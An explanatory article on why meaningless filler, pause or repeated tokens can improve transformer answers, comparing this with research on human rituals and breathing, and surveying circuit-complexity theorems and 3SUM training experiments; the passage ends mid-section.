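# Filler, pause and repeated tokens: when meaningless text gives a language model real computation

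## How a transformer spends computation on each token

A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a single symbol. Most current models write out some reasoning before they answer a hard question, which improves their answers. Since about 2023, researchers have also studied what happens when the text before the answer contains no reasoning, such as a row of dots, a count from 1 to 100, or a repeat of the question. Some models answer some questions better after such text than without it.

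In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked two large models for sums such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon (74 + 6 = 80). The instructions told the models to give only the number, immediately and without working. In one version of the prompt, "Answer:" came straight after the question. In the other, a row of dots separated the two, and the five solved examples at the top of the prompt also contained dots. In the paper's illustrated example, the model has to add the atomic numbers of iridium (77) and bromine (35). It gets the sum wrong without the dots and correctly answers 112 with them. One changed answer could be luck, but the dots also improved accuracy over many questions.

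This is puzzling because the dots are the same for every question and contain nothing about iridium, bromine or addition. A person who stares at a row of dots before answering gains time to think, but a language model does no work between one token and the next. If the dots help it calculate, the help must come from the computation it performs on the dots themselves.

### Layers, attention and the stored past

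Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language* describes the loop they run to generate text. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through a stack of layers, and uses the last list to predict the next token. That token is added to the end of the text, and the loop repeats. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

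A transformer's computation can be pictured as a grid, with the tokens along the bottom and the layers stacked above them. Each token position has its own column with one vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds to it. In the models that Brauer and colleagues studied, the vector has about 7,000 numbers and there are about 60 layers.

Each layer first uses attention to fetch information from other columns. The model computes a "query" at the current position, compares it with a "key" at each visible position, and takes a weighted mix of the "values" stored there, with the most weight on the best matches. A small network then processes the result within the one column. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and samples one of them.

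Attention lets a column read only the columns to its left, so a dot can work on a question only if it comes after the question. Because later tokens cannot change an earlier column, the model stores each column's keys and values in the KV cache rather than recomputing them, and later positions read them from there. A dot can contribute to the answer only through these stored keys and values.

### What a position can read

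When the model computes layer 20 at some position, it can read earlier positions only as they stood after layer 19. The outputs of layer 20 and above at those positions may already exist, but layer 20 can't read them. Most of what follows about hidden computation depends on this further restriction.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) state the rule formally in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*: at position *t* and layer *ℓ*, the model can use earlier states only from positions *t′* < *t* and layers *ℓ′* < *ℓ*. They call a stored intermediate result "depth-frozen" because only layers above the one that produced it can use it. The model uses the top layer's output to choose the next token, then discards it without caching it.

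In the earlier sum, suppose the model has found 77 at one dot by layer 25 and 35 at another by layer 30 (the layer numbers are invented). The answer position can read both numbers from layer 31 upwards, which leaves 30 layers to add them. If the 35 were ready only at layer 58, just two layers would remain for the addition. More dots further to the right would not help, because they could not read the 35 before layer 59 either.

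The model can get around this limit by writing the number down. The sampled token enters the next column at the bottom, so all 60 layers can process it. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes this as the only way for a transformer to pass information from later layers back to earlier ones. But as Wang and colleagues point out, one token carries at most log₂|V| bits, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of about 129,000 tokens, such as DeepSeek V3's, that is about 17 bits, computed from a vector of about 7,000 numbers.

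### Counting layers

In a model with 60 layers, processing a 20-token question takes 20 × 60 = 1,200 layer updates, where a layer update is the work of one layer at one position. A hundred dots after the question add another 100 × 60 = 6,000. Nothing uses the last layer's output at each dot, so 5,900 of these updates could in principle affect the answer, nearly five times the number used to process the question.

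The longest path is the longest chain of steps from the question to the answer in which each step uses the result of the one before. It starts at the bottom of one of the question's columns. Each layer moves it up one row, whether it stays in its column or crosses to another through attention. It cannot move sideways within a row or move down, so it reaches the top after 60 steps, whichever dots it visits. The longest path is therefore 60 layers whether there are no dots or ten thousand.

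If the model instead writes 77, then 35, then 112, each as a single token, the first token is produced after 60 layers and fed back in as input. The second can depend on the first, so the path leading to it can be 120 layers long, and the path to the third can be 180 layers long. The model processes only two more columns than if it answered at once, or 120 more layer updates, but the longest possible path is three times as long as the hundred dots allow. In general, the available depth grows with the number of generated tokens times the number of layers.

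Extra computation can add width, which is how much the model can compute in parallel, or depth, which is how many steps can follow one another. The LessWrong post *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* compares filler to making a network's layers bigger, and written reasoning to adding layers. Width helps with problems whose parts can be solved independently. For example, looking up a fact about iridium does not require one about bromine, so the model can do both lookups in the same layers, at two filler dots. Finding out when Obama's wife was born takes depth, because the model needs her name before it can look up the date. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) call computation "instance-adaptive" when a later step depends on the result of an earlier one, and they argue that it does not fit the parallel structure of filler.

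Width can also raise the score on problems that look serial, as long as some version of the solution fits into 60 layers. If a second step depends on which of five results the first step yields, a wide enough model can compute the second step for all five at once and keep only the result that applies. A commenter on the LessWrong post adds that a step that normally takes several layers may fit into fewer when the model spreads it over many positions, which frees layers for the rest of the problem.

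Counting layers is also a simplification. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count elementary operations instead. By that measure, attention over *T* positions takes about log₂ *T* steps, so doubling the length of the text adds roughly one step to each attention layer. They use the term "opaque serial depth" for the longest chain of operations without a readable intermediate step.

The count also assumes a standard transformer, in which each layer runs once per position. Some designs run the same layers several times before emitting a token, which adds sequential computation without adding text. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's Astra uses such a method, called "recurrent depth". *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as replying that the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, is within a factor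 of two of GPT-4's.

### Who writes the dots

In most experiments the researcher puts the dots into the context as prefilled tokens, which the model processes in parallel in a single forward pass. The model samples generated tokens itself, one forward pass at a time. A hundred generated dots would not give a 60-layer model a path of 6,000 layers, even though each dot is fed back in at the first layer.

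On paper the path exists, but nothing useful travels along it. If the model was going to write a dot whatever it had found so far, the dot carries no trace of what it found. The same tokens at the same positions produce the same vectors, so the columns above a given row of dots do not depend on who typed it. Extra depth comes only from tokens whose identity depends on earlier work, as with the written 77. (A model that chose between two kinds of filler, or chose when to stop, could pass some information through the choice.)

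*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) separates experiments with prefilled dots from those with generated dots because they have different selection effects. For example, a model asked to generate dots might do so on only some questions, and those questions may be easier or harder than the rest.

### Kinds of extra token

The table lists the terms for text that can come between a question and its answer. The last column gives the longest path that information about the question can take to the answer in a 60-layer model.

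| Term | What it is | What it adds about the question | Longest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler token | A dot, the next number in a count, or any other token that is the same for every question | Nothing | 60 layers |
| Pause token | A special token that developers add to the vocabulary and train the model to use as extra positions | Nothing | 60 layers |
| Repeated question | The same question, given two or more times | Nothing new | 60 layers |
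| Chain of thought | The intermediate reasoning that the model writes before its answer | Intermediate results | 60 layers for each token generated, the answer included |

A token is filler if it stays the same from question to question. Under Baherwani and colleagues' definition, even a string of random numbers is filler, as long as every question gets the same string.

Pfau and colleagues count a repeated question as filler, which is reasonable for their purpose of separating computation from written reasoning. It still deserves its own name, because the repeated text changes with the question and a second copy has a mechanical advantage that dots lack. In the first copy, the column above "tungsten" cannot use information from "carbon", because "carbon" comes later. In the second copy, every word has the complete question to its left, so the model can process "tungsten" as one half of a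 particular sum.

### Extra computation or a cue

Uplift is how much more accurate a model is with extra tokens, such as dots, than when it answers immediately. There are two possible explanations for it. The model may use the dot positions to work on the question, with the answer position collecting the results. Or the dots may act as a cue that changes how the model interprets the situation, for instance as one that calls for care. In that case, accuracy would rise even if the model computed nothing at the dot positions.

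Some of the gain from filler may come from the wording of the prompt. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, told models that the filler was there "to give you extra space to process the problem before answering", and that sentence alone could change a model's behaviour. Baherwani and colleagues allow that filler may act as a procedural cue. Another possible explanation they give is that inserted tokens shift the positions of everything after them and change the pattern of attention. For these reasons they do not credit the gain to extra computation alone.

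The layer count cannot show whether the model uses the dots for computation or only as a cue, because the 6,000 updates are capacity that a model may not use. Researchers could test this by replacing the stored keys and values at the dots with those from another question. A pure cue is the same for every question, so it should work as well as before. If the model had been working on iridium and bromine at the dots, the replacement would supply the answer position with the wrong numbers.

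## What rituals do for people

Before a difficult task, people also do things that have no obvious bearing on it. The tennis player Serena Williams bounces the ball five times before her first serve and twice before her second. The ballerina Suzanne Farrell used to pin a small toy mouse inside her leotard before she went on stage. If an act like this changes something in the performer's body or attention, it should work for anyone who does it. It might also help only people who believe in it, or nobody.

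Psychologists have suggested that rituals reduce anxiety, occupy or direct attention, and slow people down. The evidence for these ideas varies widely in quality, and the best-known experiments are among the weakest.

### Rituals and routines

There is no agreed definition of ritual. *Don't stop believing* (Brooks, Schroeder and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a fixed sequence of symbolic actions, often formal and repetitive, that "lacks direct instrumental purpose". The journal has since retracted the paper over problems with its data, but other psychologists define ritual in much the same way. *Rituals decrease the neural response to performance failure* (Hobson and colleagues, 2017) defines rituals as rigid, repetitive sequences that belong to a larger system of meaning.

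In a routine, by contrast, every step serves the goal, as when an athlete stretches to loosen her muscles. Hobson and colleagues describe an athlete who always puts on her shin pads from the bottom up and feels unready if she does it the other way round. The pads protect her either way, so only the order is ritual. Brooks and colleagues require only that some of a ritual's steps lack a practical purpose. By that standard, many sporting and religious practices combine practical and ritual parts, and when they help, the practical parts may produce all of the benefit.

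### Anxiety

Rituals tend to appear where people are anxious. Brooks and colleagues recount that in the early 1900s, the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski saw fishermen in the Trobriand Islands of Melanesia perform elaborate rituals when they sailed into dangerous seas, but not in calm, shallow water. More recently, researchers used motion capture to record people who had to speak in public, and found that anxiety made their hand movements more repetitive and rigid. These observations suggest that anxiety leads to ritual, but they don't show whether ritual then reduces anxiety. Brooks and colleagues set out to test that.

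Brooks and colleagues invented a ritual so that no participant could have feelings about it beforehand. Participants drew a picture of how they felt, sprinkled salt on it, counted to five aloud, crumpled the paper and threw it away. Then they had to sing the Journey song "Don't Stop Believin'" in front of other people or solve timed arithmetic problems. The last two experiments used a less emotional ritual. Participants counted slowly to ten and back, wrote down each number as they said it, and then salted, crumpled and threw away the paper. The table gives the published results.

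| Experiment | Participants | Measure | After the ritual | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 85 students | Singing accuracy, from karaoke software | 78.5% | 65.7% after sitting quietly |
| 1b | 167 students | Heart rate just before singing | 77.4 beats a minute | 81.4 after waiting, 80.6 after trying to calm down |
| 2 | 401 adults online, about half of them under pressure | Correct answers to eight problems, under pressure | 3.66 | 3.08 after waiting |
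| 3 | 120 adults | Correct answers to 14 problems | 10.15 | 9.15 after the same acts under another name, 8.90 after waiting |
| 4 | 89 adults | Correct answers to 14 problems | 9.50 | 8.38 after the same acts under another name |

In experiment 2 the pressure came from the instructions. Half the participants read that they would take a very difficult IQ test and lose money for wrong answers, and the other half read that they would solve some fun puzzles. The ritual made almost no difference to the puzzle group (3.67 correct answers against 3.59), which fits the idea that it works by calming nervous people.

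Experiments 3 and 4 bear most directly on the role of belief. The experimenter told one group that the counting and salting were "a short ritual" and another that they were random behaviours the researchers were trying out for other studies. Both groups did the same things for the same time, so neither the movements nor the delay can explain why the first group scored higher. Yet hardly anyone in experiment 3 thought the ritual had worked. Ratings averaged 5.03 on a scale from 1 (it harmed my performance) to 9 (it helped), and only two people chose a number above 5. Brooks and colleagues concluded that a placebo effect was unlikely to be the whole explanation, and that the acts helped because the word "ritual" gave them a symbolic meaning.

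The statistical evidence was weak even if we take the data at face value. The gap between "ritual" and "random behaviours" in experiment 3 had a p-value of 0.067, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the gap in experiment 4 was only just below it, at 0.043. In experiment 2, the test of whether the ritual helped nervous people more than relaxed ones was not significant either (p = 0.11).

There is now reason to doubt the paper's data. Engber (2024), in *The Business School Scandal That Just Keeps Getting Bigger*, an article for The Atlantic, describes an audit by Juliana Schroeder, the second author. In 2023 a group of researchers accused Francesca Gino, the fourth author, of faking data in four other papers, which Gino denies. Schroeder then began to check everything that she and Gino had published together, and the most serious problems she found in this paper had no apparent link to Gino.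 In experiment 1b, the heart rates from just before the song rise in order across more than 100 consecutive participants, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The anxiety ratings seem to run from 2 to 8, although the posted questionnaire has a five-point scale.

The journal retracted the paper on 1 October 2024. According to the retraction notice, which Engber quotes, Brooks ran both singing experiments, their raw data are not available, and the streaks in the heart rates were "unlikely to have occurred naturally". The editors did not say whether anyone had fabricated the numbers, and suggested that someone other than Brooks may have handled them before publication. Schroeder told Engber that manipulation was very likely. Gino said that she had neither collected nor analysed the singing data. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #53*, where the authors account for their data, all six of Gino's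 co-authors agree that she did not collect the data for experiments 1a, 2, 3 and 4. Three of them did not know whether she collected the data for 1b. Schroeder adds that she could not find the raw data for experiment 2 either.

Schroeder ran the remaining two experiments, which compared "ritual" with "random behaviours", herself. Their fault was less serious, in that she had dropped some data points without saying so in the paper. But with p-values of 0.067 and 0.043, leaving out a few participants could change whether the results show an effect. The idea that a name alone makes an act calming is still interesting, but it needs a new experiment.

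Several of the same authors also retracted a 2018 paper on rituals and self-control. In its first experiment, women who were trying to lose weight arranged the food on their plates in a pattern before each meal for five days, and seemed to eat about 200 fewer calories a day than a control group. Engber reports that Schroeder later found 15 women mislabeled in the spreadsheet. When she corrected the labels, the effect disappeared. The authors found no such discrepancies in the paper's other experiments.

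### Luck and belief

Studies of lucky charms come closer than studies of rituals to isolating the effect of belief, because the owner of a charm does not have to do anything. In 2010 Damisch, Stoberock and Mussweiler, psychologists at the University of Cologne, published experiments on superstition and performance. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Silly Sports Rituals?*, participants who had a lucky charm with them did better at golf, a dexterity test, a memory game and anagrams. The researchers proposed that a charm makes people more confident that they can master the task, so they set higher goals and persist for longer.

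This explanation is reasonable and involves no magic. But Hobson and colleagues note that Calin-Jageman and Caldwell reported in 2014 that they had repeated the original procedure and failed to find the effect. One failed replication does not prove that charms never help, but it does make the lucky-charm result weak evidence for claims about ritual. The Association for Psychological Science was much too confident in telling athletes that rituals will help them, however silly the rituals look.

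People's own sense that a ritual works is weak evidence too. Brooks and colleagues summarize a 2012 study by Legare and Souza, in which people's judgements of whether a ritual would be effective depended on how many steps it had and how often it repeated its procedures. People can assess both without seeing a result, so a long and exacting ritual may impress them as powerful whether or not it has ever helped anyone. Brooks and colleagues also suspect, but did not test, that a single success after a ritual may be enough to make a person repeat it.

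### Attention

The anthropologists Pascal Boyer and Pierre Liénard proposed in 2006 that ritualised behaviour is a remnant of an evolved system for detecting threats. They later suggested how it might calm people, in an account that Brooks and colleagues describe. A ritual breaks an action into many small steps, and keeping track of them fills working memory, the limited store for what people are currently thinking about, which leaves no room for worries. If this is right, the content of a ritual hardly matters as long as the ritual is demanding enough, and the ritual should end before a task such as mental arithmetic begins, because the task also needs working memory.

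Physical skills may be different. Hobson and colleagues mention the theory that people spoil a movement that has become automatic through practice when they try to control it consciously. A fixed sequence that a golfer or basketball player can perform without thinking could prevent this. An easy, familiar ritual would then be more useful than a demanding one, the opposite of what Boyer and Liénard's account implies.

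Hobson and colleagues tested whether ritual changes the brain's response to mistakes. Electrodes on the scalp pick up a negative voltage, called the error-related negativity, within about a tenth of a second of a wrong key press. It tends to be larger in people who worry a lot. Before collecting data, the researchers registered two competing predictions. A ritual might enlarge this response by making people watch more closely for errors, or shrink it by making errors upset them less.

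The analysis covered 48 students. For a week, 22 of them practised a sequence of hand positions, arm raises, claps and taps at home, while the other 26 spent the same time moving their hands to touch blocks on a screen. The experimenters never used the word "ritual". In the laboratory, the students had to press one key for the letter M and another for W as fast as they could. M came up four times out of five, so they often made mistakes on W. They completed 380 trials, went through their movements once more, and then completed another 380.

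In the ritual group the brain's response to errors shrank from −4.87 to −1.22 microvolts, while in the control group it stayed at about −2.2. The difference between the two changes was significant (p = 0.037), and Hobson and colleagues describe the result as modest support for the idea that ritual dulls the response to failure.

Even that may overstate the result. The two groups did not differ significantly after the movements. The ritual group's change was large because its response had been unusually strong at the start, and in a group of 22 such a value can move back towards the average on its own. The ritual group also did not differ from the control group in speed, error rate or reported calm, confidence and readiness. The ritual included more than a dozen slow, deep breaths, while the control task had no equivalent. If the ritual did affect the brain, the breathing may have been responsible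 rather than the fixed order or the repetition.

Much better evidence comes from pointing and calling, a practice that looks like a ritual but has an obvious purpose. *Pointing and Calling*, on the website Nippon.com, describes how Japanese train conductors point in the direction of travel before departure and announce that it is safe to start. Drivers point at things that need their attention, name them and state their condition. Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare teaches the same method to staff in other workplaces as a strict sequence. The worker looks at the object, stretches out the right arm, points with the index finger and says the object's name. The worker then raises the hand to the ear while considering whether everything is really in order, and brings it down towards the object while saying "yoshi" ("good").

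Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute tested the method in 1994 in a button-pressing task. According to the ministry, people pressed the wrong button 2.38% of the time when they neither pointed nor called, 1.0% when they only called, 0.75% when they only pointed and 0.38% when they did both. Doing both removed about five errors in six. Calling alone left 42% of the errors and pointing alone left 32%. If the two worked independently, together they would leave about 13%, and the trial found 16%. So calling and pointing seem to prevent errors largely independently.

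The ministry's chart shows these percentages but not the number of people behind them, so we can't judge the role of chance. Pressing buttons in a laboratory is also very different from driving a train. But other research supports the finding. Takahashi and Haga, in *指差呼称が記憶成績に及ぼす効果*, a study of whether pointing and calling improves memory, cite trials from 1965 and 1995 as evidence that the method prevents errors. Shigemori, Sato and colleagues (2013), in *Human error prevention effect of point and call check*, ran five experiments to find out why it does. They report that pointing brings the eyes to the target faster and that the method strengthens memory, among other effects.

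*タイムプレッシャーが指差呼称の効果と行動変容に及ぼす影響* (Kajita, 2017), a student thesis from Osaka University, is a useful check because most of the other research comes from the railway institute and its collaborators. Kajita had people compare items under time pressure, and those who pointed and called still made fewer errors. They did not remember more, which counts against the claim about memory. The task also involved some searching, and Kajita points out that a moving finger may have made the search easier.

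People know when they are pointing at a button, so some of the benefit may come from trying harder. But the method also has a physical reason to work, because a person who has to point at a switch and name its position must look at the switch and read it, even if they find the procedure ridiculous. Takahashi and Haga also mention that earlier research supported using the method when workers look at a control or have just operated it, but not when they are reading their instructions.

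### Pacing

In pointing and calling, raising the hand to the ear also creates a pause, which the ministry's instructions mark as a separate part of the movement. Many religious practices have a slower rhythm built in. In *Effect of rosary prayer and yoga mantras on autonomic cardiovascular rhythms* (2001), Bernardi, Sleight and colleagues asked 23 healthy adults in Florence and Pavia to recite the Ave Maria in Latin or a yoga mantra. They recorded heartbeat, blood pressure and blood flow to the brain, and compared recitation with free breathing and with breathing to a metronome.

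Both texts slowed breathing to almost exactly six breaths a minute, as Bernardi and colleagues report. Adults usually take between 9 and 24. At six breaths a minute, the natural rises and falls in heart rate and blood pressure became larger and moved in step with each other. The baroreflex also became more sensitive. This is the reflex that slows the heart when blood pressure rises and speeds it up when pressure falls, and its sensitivity is the change in the time between heartbeats for each unit of change in pressure. It rose from 9.5 to 11.5 milliseconds per millimetre of mercury. (In patients with heart disease, low sensitivity is a sign of a poor outlook.)

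A Catholic prayer and a yoga mantra have little in common except their rhythm, so breathing is the likely cause. A later review, *Cardiac coherence, self-regulation, autonomic stability, and psychosocial well-being*, supports this reading of the study, stating that rhythmic breathing produced the effect and random speech did not. Belief seems unnecessary, since a person can breathe in time with a metronome without any religious feeling. However, the study is small and concerns the heart and circulation. Bernardi and colleagues conclude that such formulas have favourable psychological effects, but their main measurements were all physical.

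*Meditation on OM*, a review of ancient texts and modern studies, describes a similar experiment in which 12 meditators repeated either the sacred syllable "Om" or the word "one". Heart rate and breathing slowed with both. Some effects differed, so the choice of word may have some influence, but much of the calming effect did not require a sacred word.

Slow breathing could also explain results that researchers have credited to faith. Brooks and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which Catholic students either recited the rosary or watched a religious video after an experience that made them anxious. The students who prayed calmed down more. Brooks and colleagues treat this as evidence about deeply held beliefs, but reciting the rosary also slows breathing to six breaths a minute, which watching the video did not do. A fairer test would compare the rosary with an equally slow text that means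 nothing to the person reciting it.

Research on athletes has the same difficulty. Before a free throw, many basketball players go through a fixed routine, such as spinning the ball three times and bouncing it once, and several studies found that players with a routine score more often. Hobson and colleagues see these findings as some evidence that rituals help. Brooks and colleagues are more critical, noting that most of the studies were correlational, many had fewer than ten participants, and most did not test for statistical significance. They cite one study from 2001 as an exception. Elite players have longer and more elaborate routines than novices, so a comparison of players with and without a routine may partly be a comparison of skilled players with unskilled ones.

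Some of what athletes do before they compete is also useful in itself. The British Psychological Society, in an article about the Brooks paper, noted that earlier studies of routines had included stretches and concentration exercises. Even an arbitrary routine gives a player a few seconds to settle, and that time may help no matter how the player spends it. To test this, researchers would have to ask some players to bounce the ball a fixed number of times and others to hold it for just as long.

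## What empty tokens can compute, and how models are trained to use them

Researchers have proved which problems a transformer with a fixed number of layers could solve if it had enough blank positions after the question, and which it probably could not solve however many it had. The proofs concern what some choice of weights could achieve. They don't establish whether training would find those weights, which has been the harder part in practice.

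### Shallow circuits

The proofs compare a transformer with a Boolean circuit, a network of gates that turns a string of zeros and ones into a single zero or one. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate flips its input. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest chain of gates between input and output. Gates that don't need each other's results can run at the same time, so even a huge circuit finishes in a few steps if it is shallow.

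AC0 is the class of problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with constant depth and polynomial size. Constant depth means the circuit for a million bits has no more levels than the circuit for ten. Polynomial size means the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Checking whether a string contains two ones in a row is in AC0, because a separate AND gate can test each pair of neighbouring bits and a single OR gate can combine the results.

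TC0 adds threshold gates, which output 1 if at least a set number of their inputs are 1. This lets a circuit count. The standard example of the difference is parity, which is whether a string has an odd number of 1s. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in 1984 that AC0 circuits cannot compute parity. A circuit with threshold gates can compute it in two levels. The first level has one gate for "at least one 1", one for "at least two", and so on up to the length of the string. If the string has three 1s, the first three gates output 1 and the rest output 0. The second level adds the outputs of the odd-numbered gates and subtracts those of the even-numbered ones. This gives 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, so the number of 1s is odd.

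A transformer is shallow in the same sense because it has a fixed number of layers, and each position can take input from many others through attention, much as a gate takes many inputs. But a model that answers immediately has only as many positions as the prompt has tokens. A circuit may need far more gates than that, and filler tokens can add positions to serve as the missing gates.

### What the theorems establish

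London and Kanade (2025) turned this resemblance into a proof in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*. They add a polynomial number of blank tokens to the input, each representing a gate of the circuit or a wire between two gates. The positional encodings, the numbers that mark each token's position, contain the wiring plan. Two transformer layers simulate one level of the circuit. In the first layer, each wire token copies the value of the gate at its start. In the second, each gate token collects the values from its wires and computes its output.

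The circuits a transformer can imitate in this way depend on its precision, the number of bits it uses for each number. If precision stays constant as inputs get longer, transformers with enough blank tokens can solve exactly the problems in AC0. If it grows with the logarithm of the input length, they can solve exactly those in TC0. Counting requires logarithmic precision, since a number up to 1,000 needs 10 bits and a number up to a million needs 20. Adding a polynomial number of further blank tokens cannot let the transformer solve problems outside its class, because circuits of that class can imitate it.

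London and Kanade also prove that blank tokens let constant-precision transformers solve more problems. Without the tokens, a circuit whose size is some fixed power of *n* can simulate the transformer, and some AC0 problems need larger circuits. This version of the proof allows an unrelated set of weights for each input length. When they require a simple procedure that generates the weights for every length, they can show a gap only between models of the same fixed depth, and only with more than polynomially many blank tokens. They could not prove any gap for logarithmic precision, because mathematicians know too little about which problems small TC0 circuits cannot solve. The results therefore support the paper's title for constant precision, but not for logarithmic precision, which lets models count.

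Blank tokens also cannot replace layers. London and Kanade prove, again for constant precision, that for any number of layers, some deeper model can solve problems that the shallower model cannot solve with any polynomial amount of padding.

*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) takes a different approach, using logic to prove that transformers with enough filler tokens can solve every problem in TC0. A statement such as "there are positions *i*, *j* and *k* such that..." has three variables, so for an input of length *n*, *n*³ blank tokens are enough to give each combination of values its own token. The transformer evaluates the statement at each token, then uses attention to count the tokens where it is true. Formulas of this kind can describe every problem in TC0 if they can also include the phrase "for most pairs of positions". Pfau and colleagues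 had already shown that filler could not take a transformer beyond TC0, but had left open whether it was enough to solve every problem in TC0.

The two results agree for models that can count, though they rest on different assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal use one set of weights for inputs of every length and idealise attention, so that a position reads only its best match, or the average of several equally good ones. London and Kanade let the model's vectors grow with the input and keep ordinary attention, which gives some weight to every available position. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) showed that, as long as each position holds enough bits to tell the positions apart, precision and depth affect what a padded transformer can solve, but the type of attention and the width of the vectors do not.

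None of these theorems gives a useful number of blank tokens for a real model. For a question of 100 tokens, *n*³ is a million blank tokens, while experiments in this field typically use a few hundred at most. *Think Before You Speak* (Goyal, Ji and colleagues, 2023) has a result that is closer to practice. It considers a task with more independent calculations than the input has tokens, and a two-layer transformer with enough parameters to represent all of them. The model can do the task only if it has extra positions, because each position can perform only a few operations at a time, even if the model's weights can perform many different ones.

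### Three numbers and five cups

Extra positions help with the 3SUM problem, which is to decide whether any three entries in a list add up to zero. In the version that Pfau and colleagues used, each entry is a short row of digits. Addition works digit by digit and keeps only the last digit of each sum, so 7 + 3 = 0. Take the list A = 01, B = 10, C = 73 and D = 27. The digits of B, C and D add up to 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. Both sums end in zero, so the answer is yes.

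Four entries form only four triples, but 12 entries form 220, and the number grows roughly with the cube of the length. The triples can be checked independently, so with one filler token per triple the model could check all of them at once. Pfau and colleagues describe a method that needs only one token per pair. In one layer, each dot reads two entries and adds them, so the dot for C and D gets 90. In the next layer, each dot searches the list for an entry that would bring its sum to zero, and the dot for C and D finds B = 10. The answer position then checks whether any dot found a match. A list of 12 entries needs 66 dots, compared with six for a list of four, but the number of layers stays the same.

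By contrast, a model tracking a ball under moving cups needs the result of each step before it can take the next. Say there are five cups in a row, with the ball under the first. The instructions are to swap the cups in places 1 and 4, then move every cup one place to the right and the last cup to the front, then swap the cups in places 2 and 5. The ball goes from place 1 to 4, then to 5, then to 2. If the first instruction had been to swap the cups in places 1 and 3, the ball would have gone to 3 and then to 4, and the last swap would not have moved it.

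Two neighbouring instructions can merge into one rearrangement before the ball's position is known. All pairs can merge at the same time, which halves the list, so 1,024 instructions take ten rounds instead of 1,024 steps. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, while the model's depth is fixed. More dots allow more mergers in each round but don't add rounds. Under a standard conjecture, no constant-depth method works for five or more objects, so Pfau and colleagues list chains of permutations among the problems that filler cannot make solvable.

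In practice this limit still allows for many instructions. If a round took two layers, a 60-layer model would have time for 30 rounds, enough for about a billion instructions. The model is more likely to fail because it has not learned to merge instructions in pairs. If it follows the ball from cup to cup instead, it needs at least one layer for every instruction, and dots do not help with that either.

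A chain of thought solves the problem more simply. The model writes 4, then 5, then 2, applying only one instruction each time to the place it has just written. London and Kanade cite earlier work showing that transformers that write a polynomial number of such steps can solve every problem in P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Almost nobody expects TC0 to contain all of P, although nobody has ruled this out either.

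Merrill and Sabharwal also studied an option between the two, in which the model runs a block of its layers several times before it answers. If the number of repeats grows with the logarithm of the input length, the model can solve the cups problem. With padding and somewhat more repeats, it can solve every problem that parallel computers can solve quickly. Under the usual conjectures, chain of thought can solve even more problems, but the model has to produce its tokens one after another.

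| What the model has | What it adds | Problems it can solve |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomially many blank tokens, constant precision | Width | AC0 |
| Polynomially many blank tokens, logarithmic precision | Width | TC0 |
| The same, with layers that repeat a number of times that grows with a power of log *n* | Width and some depth | NC, the problems that parallel computers can solve quickly |
| Polynomially many written reasoning steps | Depth | P |

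### A small model learns to use dots

In 2024, Pfau and colleagues tested whether a transformer can learn the parallel method for 3SUM. They used a scaled-down version of Llama, Meta's family of language models, with four layers and 34 million parameters, and trained it from random weights on ten million 3SUM problems. They trained one version to answer immediately. They trained the other on an equal mix of problems with dots and problems with a written chain of thought, then tested it only on problems with dots.

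With lists of six entries, each three digits long, the model learned the task with or without filler dots. A gap appeared as the lists got longer. At 12 entries, the model with filler still answered every problem correctly, while the model without it scored 66%, which Pfau and colleagues consider close to chance. Too little training probably doesn't explain the gap, because the model without filler went through the data 25 times and the model with filler only five times.

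The dots also helped more when each entry had more digits. They began to help at six digits per entry for lists of eight, and at three digits for lists of ten. From these results, Pfau and colleagues expected that adding whole numbers would be too simple for large models to benefit from filler, but some later models did improve at arithmetic with filler, without being trained to use it.

The model learned 3SUM with filler and failed to learn it without, but this doesn't quite rule out the existence of weights that would let it answer immediately. Pfau and colleagues mention an earlier theoretical estimate that a transformer with ten million parameters could handle lists of up to 10,000 entries. They call the estimate unrealistic because it leaves out how hard such weights are to learn. They may well be right, but in that case at least part of the benefit of filler is that it makes a solution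 easier to find.

They also checked that the model was computing something at the dots. They froze a model that had learned to solve lists of 14 entries with 184 dots, then retrained only its last attention layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with more dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. On a problem easy enough for the model to solve without filler, 2% of the dots were enough for a perfect score. The number of dots therefore mattered when the problem was hard, so the retrained layer was not simply solving it by itself.

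A second task was closer to repeating a question. The model had to count the pairs in a list that add up to zero, but all the digits had been shifted, and only the last token of the input revealed the shift. The model could not start work while it was reading the list. The filler came after that last token and repeated the shifted list with dots in between, so it added no new information. The best of five training runs scored 93.6% with this filler, 78.7% without it and 95.1% with a written chain of thought.

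### Why the dots are hard to train

Pfau and colleagues got these results only when the training data also included written chains of thought that listed the sums of all pairs in a fixed order (11, 74, 28, 83, 37 and 90 for the list of four above). The model can compute these same sums in parallel at the dots, so each written sum showed it what it could usefully compute at the corresponding position.

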